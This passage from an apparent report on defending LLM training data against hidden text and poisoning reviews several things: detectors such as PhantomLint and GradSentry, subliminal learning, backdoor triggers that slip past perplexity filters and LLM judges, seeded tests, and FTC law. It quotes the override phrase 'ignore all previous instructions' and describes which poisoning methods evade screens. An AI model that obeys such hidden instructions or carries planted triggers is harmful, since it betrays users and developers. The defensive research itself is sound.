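| Real documents with visible prompts | 6 | Flagged none |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025 | 3,257 | Flagged 3, all false alarms |

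The false positive rate, the share of harmless documents that a screen wrongly flags, comes from the conference papers alone:

3 ÷ 3,257 ≈ 0.092%

All three errors began with an OCR failure. In two papers, OCR misread letters outside the English alphabet, and in the third it could not read a passage in very small type. A dataset with many languages would probably cause more errors like the first two.

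The 16 synthetic PDFs and 10 synthetic web pages covered nine hiding methods, so they are good evidence that the comparison works for many methods. The real documents are weaker evidence of how much hidden text the tool would miss. Murray found many of them by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's default list of ten phrases. Documents with differently worded hidden text were therefore less likely to be in the test.

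The result for the conference papers is similarly uncertain. Murray chose them because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The papers' authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

### Which pages to render

The two methods differ greatly in speed. The program that Nakibly and Babo used to find hidden HTML comments processed about 4,300 items per second on a single laptop-class machine. At that speed, a billion documents would take less than three days. On a laptop from 2021, PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds for a conference paper and 44 seconds for the real documents, most of which were short. At 44 seconds each, a billion documents would take that laptop about 1,400 years.

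This comparison is rough because GitHub comments are often shorter than web pages, searching for HTML comments is a different task from checking every code point, and PhantomLint is a prototype. But even if rendering were 100 times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than the GitHub scan. PhantomLint also already saves time by using OCR only on blocks with suspicious phrases.

A curator can run the character scan on everything right after extraction, and render pages only after the quality filters have discarded most of them. This means keeping the original HTML of the remaining pages. That HTML may not be enough, since style sheets and images are often in separate files that the curator would have to download again, and those files may have changed since the crawl.

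Even then, only some of the remaining pages can go through rendering. The best candidates are probably:

- pages on which the character scan found something suspicious
- pages whose markup contains signs of hiding, such as a style that makes text transparent, if the extractor kept the affected text
- documents from sources that anyone can edit
- a random sample of all other pages, to reveal hiding methods that the first three groups miss

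If these groups made up one page in a thousand, a curator would have to render a million pages from a billion-page dataset. At 44 seconds per page, 100 laptops could do this in about five days. Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to render completely. One laptop would need about five days to render 10,000 documents.

A program can also look for hidden text without OCR by checking the colour, size and position that a browser reports for each piece of text. Khodayari and colleagues used such checks to decide whether instructions on web pages were visible. These checks should be faster than OCR, but they can detect only the hiding methods that the program's author thought of.

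### Looking for more than instructions

PhantomLint was built to find prompts that try to influence an AI system as it reads a document, and its list of phrases suits that purpose. The list includes commands to ignore instructions, requests for a positive review, and claims that a job candidate is well qualified. Text written for training need not resemble any of these. PhantomLint would probably not have examined the gibberish documents in Anthropic's experiment or the false changelogs in the study of terminal agents, even if they had been white text on a white background, because its first step would have found no suspicious phrase.

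The experiment by Braun and colleagues supports this concern. Besides InvisibleText and the gibberish detector, they tested two AI classifiers designed to recognise prompt injection, which is an attempt to give a model new instructions. Because a trigger is not an instruction, neither classifier flagged more than a negligible share of the prompts with triggers, whether the trigger was the omicron or an ordinary word such as "freedom".

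Murray designed the algorithm so that users can replace the phrase search with another test. A curator could, for example, select every block above a certain length, text to which a model assigns unusually low probability, or passages that recur on unrelated websites. These tests do not depend on the text addressing an AI system, but we know of no study of their use with render-and-compare on training data.

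A curator could reasonably delete all text that a person would not have seen, including hidden menus and leftover notes, without judging its content. Wrongly removing a paragraph from a training dataset is usually a trivial loss. Someone who checks job applications, by contrast, has to know whether hidden text is an attempt to cheat, because a false accusation could harm the applicant.

But without the phrase search, every OCR failure would count as hidden text. The 0.092% rate would no longer apply, since the tool currently ignores any unreadable passage that does not resemble an instruction. Mathematical formulas, small captions and scripts that the OCR software reads badly would look hidden, and automatic deletion would remove them. A curator would have to measure these errors separately for each script before letting the software delete anything.

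## What can screening for hidden text not catch?

Character scans and rendering don't flag an ordinary, fully visible document, because the model receives the same text that a person sees. Hu and colleagues used false changelogs as poison, and Graf and colleagues planted comments favouring one company. These texts were readable and would pass both checks. A careful reviewer might still doubt their claims, but a document can also influence a model without making any claim.

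### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even if the output has no apparent connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it with open models:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
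2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

Nief and colleagues used 10,000 number lists per dataset and asked each student model 50 questions, 100 times each. With wolf as the animal, and with teacher and student both copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best setting for that prompt. There was no effect for dolphins. A reviewer of this data would see only lists of numbers, with no invisible characters or suspicious phrases.

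The effect seems to require a teacher and student that started from the same base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Phantom Transfer* that it almost disappeared when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which may be compatible. Zur and colleagues (2025) suggested that tokens are entangled. A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions to distinguish them, so making "owl" more likely can also make an unrelated number such as "087" more likely, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to a few positions in the lists where the teacher and student would have chosen different digits. The effect vanished when they left those positions out of the training.

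Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a common type of fine-tuning adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each of the model's original weight matrices W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its strength. At rank 2, only 1.0% of answers mentioned wolves. The share peaked at rank 32 and fell to 22.0% at rank 256, and the researchers found no effect when they trained all of the model's weights. The share also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The 50.4% result came from a student that had the same system prompt in training and testing. Without the prompt in the test, the share was 12.9%.

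By this account, subliminal learning is fragile. But Cloud and colleagues found it more reliably in OpenAI's models, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the account applies there, because the company does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

These experiments involved fine-tuning. A model in pretraining starts from random weights, so it would not normally share a starting point with a model that wrote some of its data. Developers have more reason for concern when they fine-tune a model on the output of a closely related model.

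### Improbable text and unusual words

Some screening methods look for poison whether or not it is visible. A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns low probability, which should help against gibberish or a trigger made of rare characters. Quality filters can also help. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of poisoning in pretraining, a standard quality classifier rated all of the poisoned text as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make the text inconspicuous.

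*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on four question-and-answer datasets, using an open model with 7 billion parameters. One defence, ONION, deletes words that make a text less probable. It is meant for prompts given to a trained model, but it relies on the same signal as a perplexity filter. When the trigger was a rare string such as "cf", ONION reduced the attack's success rate from 84.6% to 5.9% on one dataset, but only from 98.8% to 96.4% on another. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, no single word stood out, and the attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time on every dataset. ONION also deleted useful words, which lowered the accuracy of ordinary answers by 8 to 25 percentage points.

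A perplexity filter removes improbable text, which relies on poison being less fluent than normal text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned examples had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones, so the filter caught few of them.

Comparing word frequencies can reveal a pattern that no single document shows. A program counts each word in the suspect dataset, divides that count by the word's count in a reference dataset, and flags documents containing words with a high ratio. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold so that the check would flag 5% of a clean dataset, and they report that the check stopped standard poisoning attacks.

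Comparing word counts with reference data exposes rare triggers more easily than common ones. If a word never occurs in the reference data, 250 poisoned documents make it stand out clearly. If it already occurs 100,000 times, 250 more occurrences raise the count by only 0.25%. The reference data also has to be clean, and similar enough to the suspect data that the name of a new product doesn't look like a trigger.

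### Groups of similar examples

Poisoned examples often share a trigger or an output, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of the data. To check for this, a program turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of similar texts. Clustering methods then look for separate groups of embeddings. Spectral methods find the directions in which the embeddings vary most and flag examples that lie far along them.

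Other methods use gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model. GradSentry calculates the gradient for the model's last layer and breaks it down into 16 independent directions of change, with strengths σ₁ to σ₁₆. It then measures how evenly the change is spread:

H = −(1/ln 16) × Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all directions are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to have a high H because they teach a model both to answer a question and to connect a trigger with a response.

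GradSentry was compared with two clustering methods, CUBE and GraCeFul. CUBE groups examples by the model's internal representations of them, and GraCeFul groups them by their gradients. In the main test, 10% of the examples were poisoned. The table shows each method's recall (the share of poisoned examples it caught) and the share of harmless examples it wrongly flagged in separate tests without any poison.

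| Method | Recall across 16 tests | Harmless examples flagged, average | Harmless examples flagged, worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98.2–100% | 26.6% | 43.2% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5–100% | 20.6% | 47.5% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 2.8% | 10.6% |

Clustering works poorly when the data contains no poison, because the program may flag an ordinary group of unusual examples as an attack. It also works poorly when poisoned examples are too rare to form a group, or so common that they become the majority. GradSentry avoids this by scoring each example separately, and its recall stayed perfect at poison levels from 1% to 90%.

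This is good evidence about only one kind of attack, because all of the poisoned answers ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. GradSentry also caught every example of an attack that the researchers designed to evade it, but that attack kept the link. We therefore cannot tell whether GradSentry would detect a plausible false statement. The lowest poison level tested was also about 6,000 times the 0.00016% that was enough in the largest gibberish experiment.

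GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. At that speed, one processor would need about 230 to 580 days to screen a billion examples, and a large developer could divide the work among many machines. But web documents are often longer than these questions, and Zhao and colleagues say the method's use in pretraining needs more research.

An attacker can try to make each example look normal, but the examples still have to push the model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to screen images paired with text. It looks for repeated phrases and for pairs whose text and image have different neighbours, then flags examples that rank highly on several of these measures. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It still failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it removed clean data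 even when there was no poison. The researchers did not test it on text alone.

### Asking a language model to judge

A curator can also ask a language model whether each document looks suspicious. Draganov and colleagues found that this also stopped standard attacks. The model can detect a harmful request, or an answer that does not fit its question, even if the wording is new.

A model used as a judge mainly responds to how a text looks. *AgentDrift* (2026) tested this on records of AI agents at work, including some agents that an attacker had hijacked. It reports that a model checking the records' labels accepted 89.6% of the normal records but only 3.6% of the fully hijacked ones, although a program had confirmed that the labels in both groups were in a valid order. Many of the model's objections concerned how realistic or obvious the attack was. The model also accepted only 0.4% of the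 "hard negatives", a term that usually means harmless examples that resemble attacks.

Ordinary writing can cause false alarms too. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model acting as a security auditor flagged 242 emails from the energy company Enron, about 4% of the collection, as potentially deceptive towards an AI system. The paper attributes the flags to the emails' informal style.

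A judge has little basis for flagging poisoned data that looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that resembled normal training data. Most of them escaped both a judge and three programs for detecting unusual text. The number lists in subliminal learning are an extreme case, because they contain nothing for a judge to flag.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

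Data attribution looks for the training examples that caused a particular behavior in a trained model. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) applied it to OLMo 2, an open model whose developer also publishes the training data. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. It did so in 7.63% of tests, and almost never before that training.

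Nobody had planted this behaviour. Each of the 378,341 training examples had a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, graded by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some examples, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

To find these examples, the researchers recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They subtracted the activations for a refusal from those for a harmful answer to get a vector b, which represents the unwanted behaviour. For each training example, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one to get a vector d. They then ranked the examples by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

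score = (b · d) / (‖b‖ × ‖d‖)

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked examples and training again cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.86%. Removing 30,000 random examples instead resulted in a rate of 6.67%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked examples cut the rate by 78%, but the model's score on a mathematics test dropped from 72.5% to 68.2%.

Ranking all the examples this way cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for a language-model judge. But when the researchers removed only 3,000 examples, the two more expensive methods reduced harmful answers more.

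Retraining a model without the suspect examples can provide strong evidence that they contributed to a behaviour. But someone has to notice the behaviour first, which is difficult with a backdoor. Xiao and Aranguri partly avoided this problem by grouping changes in the model's answers to ordinary prompts, and so discovered the effect of word limits. A person still had to interpret the groups, and ordinary prompts would probably not contain a rare trigger.

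Attribution is also harder in larger models, because existing methods do not scale well to the number of parameters in modern models (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025). Different methods can also give different results about which data mattered. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports a claim they already want to make.

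### Records of where the data came from

In February 2026, Draganov and colleagues reported a form of poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of whole datasets and tests of the trained model.

A provenance record includes where a document came from, when the curator collected it and what happened to it afterwards. For text written by a model, it can also include the model's name. The name matters for subliminal learning because a developer cannot tell from the teacher's numbers alone whether the teacher and student are related. A developer with good records could avoid fine-tuning on data from a related model that has an unknown or unwanted trait.

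The OLMo 2 experiment provides some evidence that such records are useful. Twenty models had written the answers in the training data, and the records showed which model wrote each one. Xiao and Aranguri found that some models had written a disproportionate share of the most harmful preferred answers. Removing all data from the four most over-represented models reduced harmful answers by 85%, to 1.17%, without lowering the mathematics score. This worked better than removing or correcting individual examples.

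However, the records alone would not have shown the researchers that those four models were the ones to remove. They needed attribution for that, as the over-represented sources also included well-known systems such as GPT-4o and Google's Gemma. Even an accurate record cannot show that a source is safe, because an attacker may have posted on the reputable website it names. For most web pages, a curator cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the text.

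### Testing the trained model

Tests of a trained model can find an effect even if nobody recognised its cause in the data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner for such tests. The scanner makes a model reproduce memorised training examples, looks for recurring strings in them, and tests whether any of those strings change the model's behaviour as a backdoor trigger would.

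According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags as many as 20% of clean models could still raise no false alarms by chance. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

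*ToxScreen* tested a defender who has the model and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model to compare it with. For one method, the researchers tried about 24,000 tokens in turn and ranked them by how often each one produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. *ToxScreen* also describes three more complex search methods, which never found the trigger and instead found strings that bypass the safety training of models in general.

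This test favoured the defender because the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. A search through single tokens would not try a long sequence of invisible characters, and there are far too many sequences to try them all. Such a search would also miss a backdoor that responds to a subject instead of a phrase. One set of models in the benchmark wrote negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up.

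Another approach does not require the defender to know what behaviour to look for. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then give both models other prompts and look for large differences. The public model should match the suspect model on everyday subjects but not on a hidden behaviour that it never encountered in training.

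The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the relevant groups were nearer the top. The score was 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It was 0.40 for a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary code word, compared with 0.17. The method needs a reference model that lacks the behaviour, and test prompts that are close to the trigger. If the trigger is a meaningless string of invisible characters, there may be no prompts close to it.

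Draganov and colleagues' audits of their trained models sometimes revealed an attack, but were less successful when the behaviour had a trigger. A developer also learns the result of an audit only after paying for the training. When an audit finds something, the developer can trace it to particular documents only if they kept the data and a record of its sources.

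## How good must a screen be, and how can that be measured?

A screen can miss some poisoned documents and still protect a model, as long as too few get through for the model to learn the behaviour. If an attacker places M poisoned documents and the screen has recall r, the number that get through is

M × (1 − r)

In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size, and attacks with 250 succeeded. If we treat 100 as the most a screen may let through, its recall must be at least 1 − 100/M, where M is the number of poisoned documents in the training data. That means at least 60% against 250 documents, 90% against 1,000 and 99% against 10,000.

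This calculation makes three assumptions:

- The limit is 100 for every attack. It comes from one simple behaviour and visible text, and a backdoor in a fine-tuning adapter needed only 23 examples. With a limit of 20, recall against 1,000 documents would have to be over 98%.
- All the poisoned documents reach the screen. In practice, extraction and quality filters discard many of them, which helps the curator.
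- The screen is equally likely to catch each one, whatever the hiding method.

Better recall also forces an attacker to place more documents. To get 250 documents past a screen with 90% recall, an attacker has to place 2,500. At 99% recall, the number rises to 25,000.

### Why average recall misleads

The assumption of equal chances is the least realistic. An attacker will probably produce all the documents with the same program and hide the text in the same way, so a rule tends to catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

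The Pile's cleaning pipeline removed about 5% of the invisible characters that Li, Eichler and colleagues tested, but that average doesn't predict how well it would handle a particular attack. If an attacker put the zero-width no-break space in 1,000 documents, the pipeline would remove it from all of them, but it would remove nothing if the attacker used the ordinary zero-width space instead.

A high average recall can hide the same problem. Suppose a screen catches every document that uses any of 19 hiding methods, but none that use a twentieth. Its average recall across the 20 methods is 95%, so the formula predicts that 50 of 1,000 poisoned documents will get through. But an attacker who uses only the twentieth method gets all 1,000 through.

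That method may be easy to find, since anyone can run an open-source screen on their own documents first. An attacker who cannot do this could still divide 5,000 documents evenly among the 20 methods, and 250 would get through. A curator should therefore measure recall for each method and pay most attention to the lowest figure.

### False alarms and spot checks

Murray measured a false positive rate of 0.092% for PhantomLint, the tool that compares a document's text with its rendered image. Suppose that rate also holds for a billion web documents, 250 of which are poisoned, and that the tool catches all 250. The number of false alarms would be

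1,000,000,000 × 0.00092 = 920,000

Only about one flag in 3,700 would be correct. At a minute per flag, one person would need more than eight working years to review them. The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from three errors in 3,257 conference papers. A 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.27%, or 190,000 to 2.7 million false alarms.

If the curator deletes flagged documents without reviewing them, the same error rate matters much less. A dataset of a billion documents can lose 920,000 with little harm. However, languages that the OCR software reads badly might lose far more documents than others.

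Reading a random sample avoids false alarms from software, but the sample has to be enormous. If a team reads n documents from this dataset, its chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)ⁿ

Reading 10,000 documents gives the team only about a 0.25% chance of encountering one with hidden text. For a 95% chance, the team would have to read about 12 million, which would take one person about 110 working years at one minute per document.

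### Planting documents to test the screen

Real poison cannot show a screen's recall, because nobody knows how many documents the screen missed. A seeded test solves this by secretly adding a known number of harmless documents with hidden text:

1. Write the documents, called seeds, and keep a private list of them and their hiding methods.
2. Mix them into the raw data before text extraction, without telling the people who run the screen.
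3. Process the data as usual.
4. Count how many seeds reached the screen with their hidden text intact, and how many of those it caught.

Step 4 matters because other parts of the pipeline also remove text. A quality filter may discard a seed before it reaches the screen, and that removal is not evidence that the screen works. The filters that Graf and colleagues studied passed only about 5.5% of pages with planted comments. If a rendering check comes after filters like these, about 5,500 seeds would have to enter the pipeline for 300 to reach the check.

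Suppose the screen catches all n seeds that reach it. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a screen that catches all 300 seeds in a test has a miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The table shows how many seeds a screen must catch without a miss to demonstrate the recall calculated earlier, with the same limit of 100.

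| Poisoned documents placed | Recall needed | Seeds needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Over 60% | 6 |
| 1,000 | Over 90% | 29 |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 299 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 2,995 |

One miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and two misses raise it to about 2.1%.

In Murray's test on real documents, PhantomLint found all 113 hidden prompts. Under the rule, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3/113, or about 2.7%, so as many as 270 of 10,000 similar hidden prompts could get through. The limit doesn't apply to hidden text worded differently from the prompts in the test.

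### One test for each hiding method

Medical researchers use the rule of three when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to analysing such trials, warns that finding no cases does not prove a drug safe, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex.

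Hiding methods are the subgroups here. If a curator divides 300 seeds among 20 methods, each method gets 15. Even if the screen catches them all, the miss rate for any one method could be as high as 18%. To show a miss rate below 1% for each method, the curator needs about 300 seeds per method, or 6,000 in total. To be 95% confident about all 20 methods at once, the curator needs about 600 per method, or 12,000 in total, which is only 0.0012% of a billion documents.

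The seeds for each method also have to differ from each other. A fixed rule treats 300 copies of the same page alike, so they amount to one test. A curator could vary the language, the page layout, and the length and position of the hidden text.

The test also needs harmless documents that resemble the seeds, such as Persian text that needs zero-width non-joiners or pages with hidden menus. Otherwise, a screen that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

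### Seeded tests in airports and hospitals

We know of no published seeded test of a screen for pretraining data, but airports routinely use seeded tests on their baggage screeners. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener notices the item, then tells the screener that the item was not real.

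Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added an item to 2.9% of bags during that time. The researchers compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security in their bags.

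Screeners who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones. The researchers warn that someone who finds 90% of projected items should not be expected to find 90% of actual threats. A seeded test of training data could likewise show which of two screens is better but overstate the recall of both.

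One possible reason for the gap is that some projected images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could make the tests less effective. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Seeds in a dataset could have similar flaws, for example if they all came from one template or had the same file date.

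Scores on the projected images also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise images they had seen before; the data were not enough to tell which. As more scores approached 100%, differences between screeners became harder to measure. To reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, the airport needed 93 images per screener at the start and 189 by the end. Developers who remember old seeds could adjust their software to catch them, even though the software itself does not remember them.

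European Union rules for airports address some of these problems. Screeners must get no warning that a test image is coming. When the system shows a stored image of a whole bag, it must reasonably ensure that a screener does not see the same one again within 12 months. Only authorised people may manage the system, and a public authority must check that the images are realistic and up to date. A curator could similarly restrict access to the list of seeds and replace the seeds for each test.

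The choice of what to test is just as important. In *Aviation Security* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. One of TSA's two testing offices chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement instead of using TSA's risk assessments. GAO concluded that TSA had limited assurance that this office was testing for the most likely threats. Similarly, a curator who makes seeds only with familiar hiding methods will learn little about how well the screen catches text hidden in other ways.

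Detection rates also vary too much between tests to assume that the rate from one will hold in another. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported on a different set of US tests. Their source said that screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time and that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark", whereas screeners at the European airport missed 21% of the items.

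### Why seeds should be rare

People may perform better in a test that contains many seeds than in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in breast cancer screening in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, and none reported recognising an added case.

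Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in one laboratory session. They missed only 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital had missed were found by all six radiologists. The two settings differed in other ways, but the result matches laboratory studies in which people overlook targets more often when they are rare.

A program that applies fixed rules is not affected by how rare its targets are, but the people who review its flags may be. If a program flags 99% of poisoned documents and reviewers wrongly clear 30% of those, the combined recall is

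0.99 × 0.70 ≈ 69%

About 307 of 1,000 poisoned documents would then get through, whereas the program alone would have let through only 10. The 30% comes from a very different task, so this is only an illustration. A seeded test should therefore include the reviewers, and seeds should be rare among the flags they see.

### Removing the seeds

In January 2010, Slovak police hid explosives in an airline passenger's luggage to test sniffer dogs. According to the Slovak government's account, given in the Irish Times article *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog found the explosives and its handler removed one batch, but was called away and forgot the second. The passenger unknowingly flew to Dublin with it. The Associated Press reported that the police had planted items in nine bags and security had missed one, while the Slovak government said that only one passenger's bag was involved. In both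 accounts, the police failed to recover everything they had planted.

The Associated Press also reported that Dublin's airport tests its screeners only with bags that security officers control. A curator can similarly run the test on a copy of the data that is never used for training. This works well for software if the version and settings match the real run, but human reviewers might be more careful if they knew they were working on a test copy.

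If the seeds go into the real data, then before training starts the curator has to remove any that the screen missed. An exact search for the original file may fail because cleaning can change a document. It is safer to give each seed an identifier that stays with it through every step, and to search for its visible text as well.

The seeds should also be harmless if some remain in the data. They should contain no instructions or false claims, and each should hide a different sequence so that the model does not see the same one hundreds of times. Before training, the curator can check that every seed on the list is accounted for, whether a filter discarded it, the screen caught it or someone removed it afterwards. If any are missing, training should wait until the curator has found them.

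## What must developers already disclose about their training data?

We know of no law in the United States or the European Union that expressly requires developers to look for hidden text in training data, or to tell the public whether they did. Both the US and the EU ban false claims about screening. California and the EU require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the EU requires more detailed records that regulators can ask to see. The closest rule to a screening requirement is an EU rule for "high-risk" AI systems that mentions data poisoning by name.

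### A false claim under US law

The main federal consumer protection law in the US is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, 2018). The FTC (1980) explained in a policy statement on unfairness that Congress kept the wording general because a complete list of unfair practices would soon go out of date.

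The FTC (1983) described its test for deception in a second policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

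The FTC does not have to show that the practice actually deceived anyone.

If a developer writes on its website, "We screen all our training data for hidden text," but runs no screen, the FTC would have an easy case. The claim is clear and false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material because a company is unlikely to advertise something its customers don't care about.

A developer is more likely to run some kind of screen and overstate what it covers. For example, the scanner InvisibleText misses variation selectors. A developer that uses it could truthfully say that it screens for invisible characters, but customers might think the screen covers all the well-known ones. The FTC calls this an implied claim. The FTC can often identify such a claim from the statement itself, but sometimes it needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey. If the developer addresses security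 engineers, the FTC considers how a reasonable security engineer would understand the statement.

Vague praise such as "world-class data hygiene" is probably puffery, which the FTC generally ignores because consumers do not take it seriously. But "Our data contains no hidden text" is a factual claim, so a company needs a reasonable basis for it before making it. A seeded test could support a statement about the screen's miss rate, but not a claim that the data contains no hidden text. A correction in the fine print may not help, because many consumers never read it.

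### When a developer says nothing

Under the FTC's 1983 statement, an omission is misleading if consumers need the missing information to avoid being misled by a claim or by their own reasonable expectations. The FTC says not all omissions are deceptive, even when consumers would benefit from the information. It once rejected a general requirement for nutrition information in advertisements because whether consumers needed that information would depend on what each advertisement claimed.

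A developer's silence about screening could therefore be deceptive if the developer had made a related claim, such as "we carefully vet every source", or if consumers reasonably expected developers to screen their data. The FTC can sometimes presume such an expectation but may need evidence, and we know of no survey that has asked consumers about screening. Developers would probably also dispute that information about screening is material. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, report that the AI company xAI has argued in court that consumers do not care about training data.

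The FTC could also argue that anyone who sells a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, and an AI agent that uploads its user's passwords is not. But this argument depends on a defect in the finished model, so it would not apply to a developer whose unscreened model happened to work properly.

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. Since 1994, section 5 has allowed the FTC to declare a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh the injury.

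In a case against a developer that trains on unscreened data without saying so, the FTC would find it hardest to prove that injury was likely. Stolen passwords or money would count as substantial injury, and so would a small harm to many people. But the FTC does not act on speculative harms, and we know of no released model in which hidden text has implanted a backdoor.

The FTC would find it much easier to show that consumers cannot avoid the injury. Consumers cannot see the training data and would not recognise a trigger. In theory they could hire experts to test the model, but according to the 1980 statement this may be too expensive for an individual.

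Whether the benefits outweigh the injury depends on the kind of screening. A developer would struggle to justify leaving out a character scan, which takes little compute, but could more easily justify not rendering every page of a web crawl. The FTC also has to consider the burden a remedy would place on society.

Staying silent might itself be unfair, separately from failing to screen. The FTC's 1980 statement says that sellers can hinder free choice when they "withhold or fail to generate critical price or performance data". Its examples are home insulation and the octane ratings of petrol, for which the FTC had written disclosure rules. But it also says that leaving out complex technical data may keep a product's price down. A screen's recall could count as critical performance data or as complex technical data, and we know of no FTC rule that settles the question for training data.

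If a developer falsely claims to screen its training data, the FTC can bring a deception case without proving unfairness. If a model trained on the unscreened data caused harm, the false claim would also help prove unfairness, because customers who believed the claim had less reason to protect themselves.

### How data security became a duty

The FTC has already used section 5 to require companies to take reasonable care of customers' data, a duty the law does not mention. The best-known case involved the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment information from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable form, allowed passwords that were easy to guess, and failed to use firewalls where needed. It called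 these failures unfair and the security claims in Wyndham's privacy policy deceptive.

Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. In 2015, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit disagreed and let the unfairness claim proceed. The court reasoned that a company could compare the probability and size of the harm to consumers with the cost of better security. Wyndham settled later that year, so the courts never decided whether its security was unfair.

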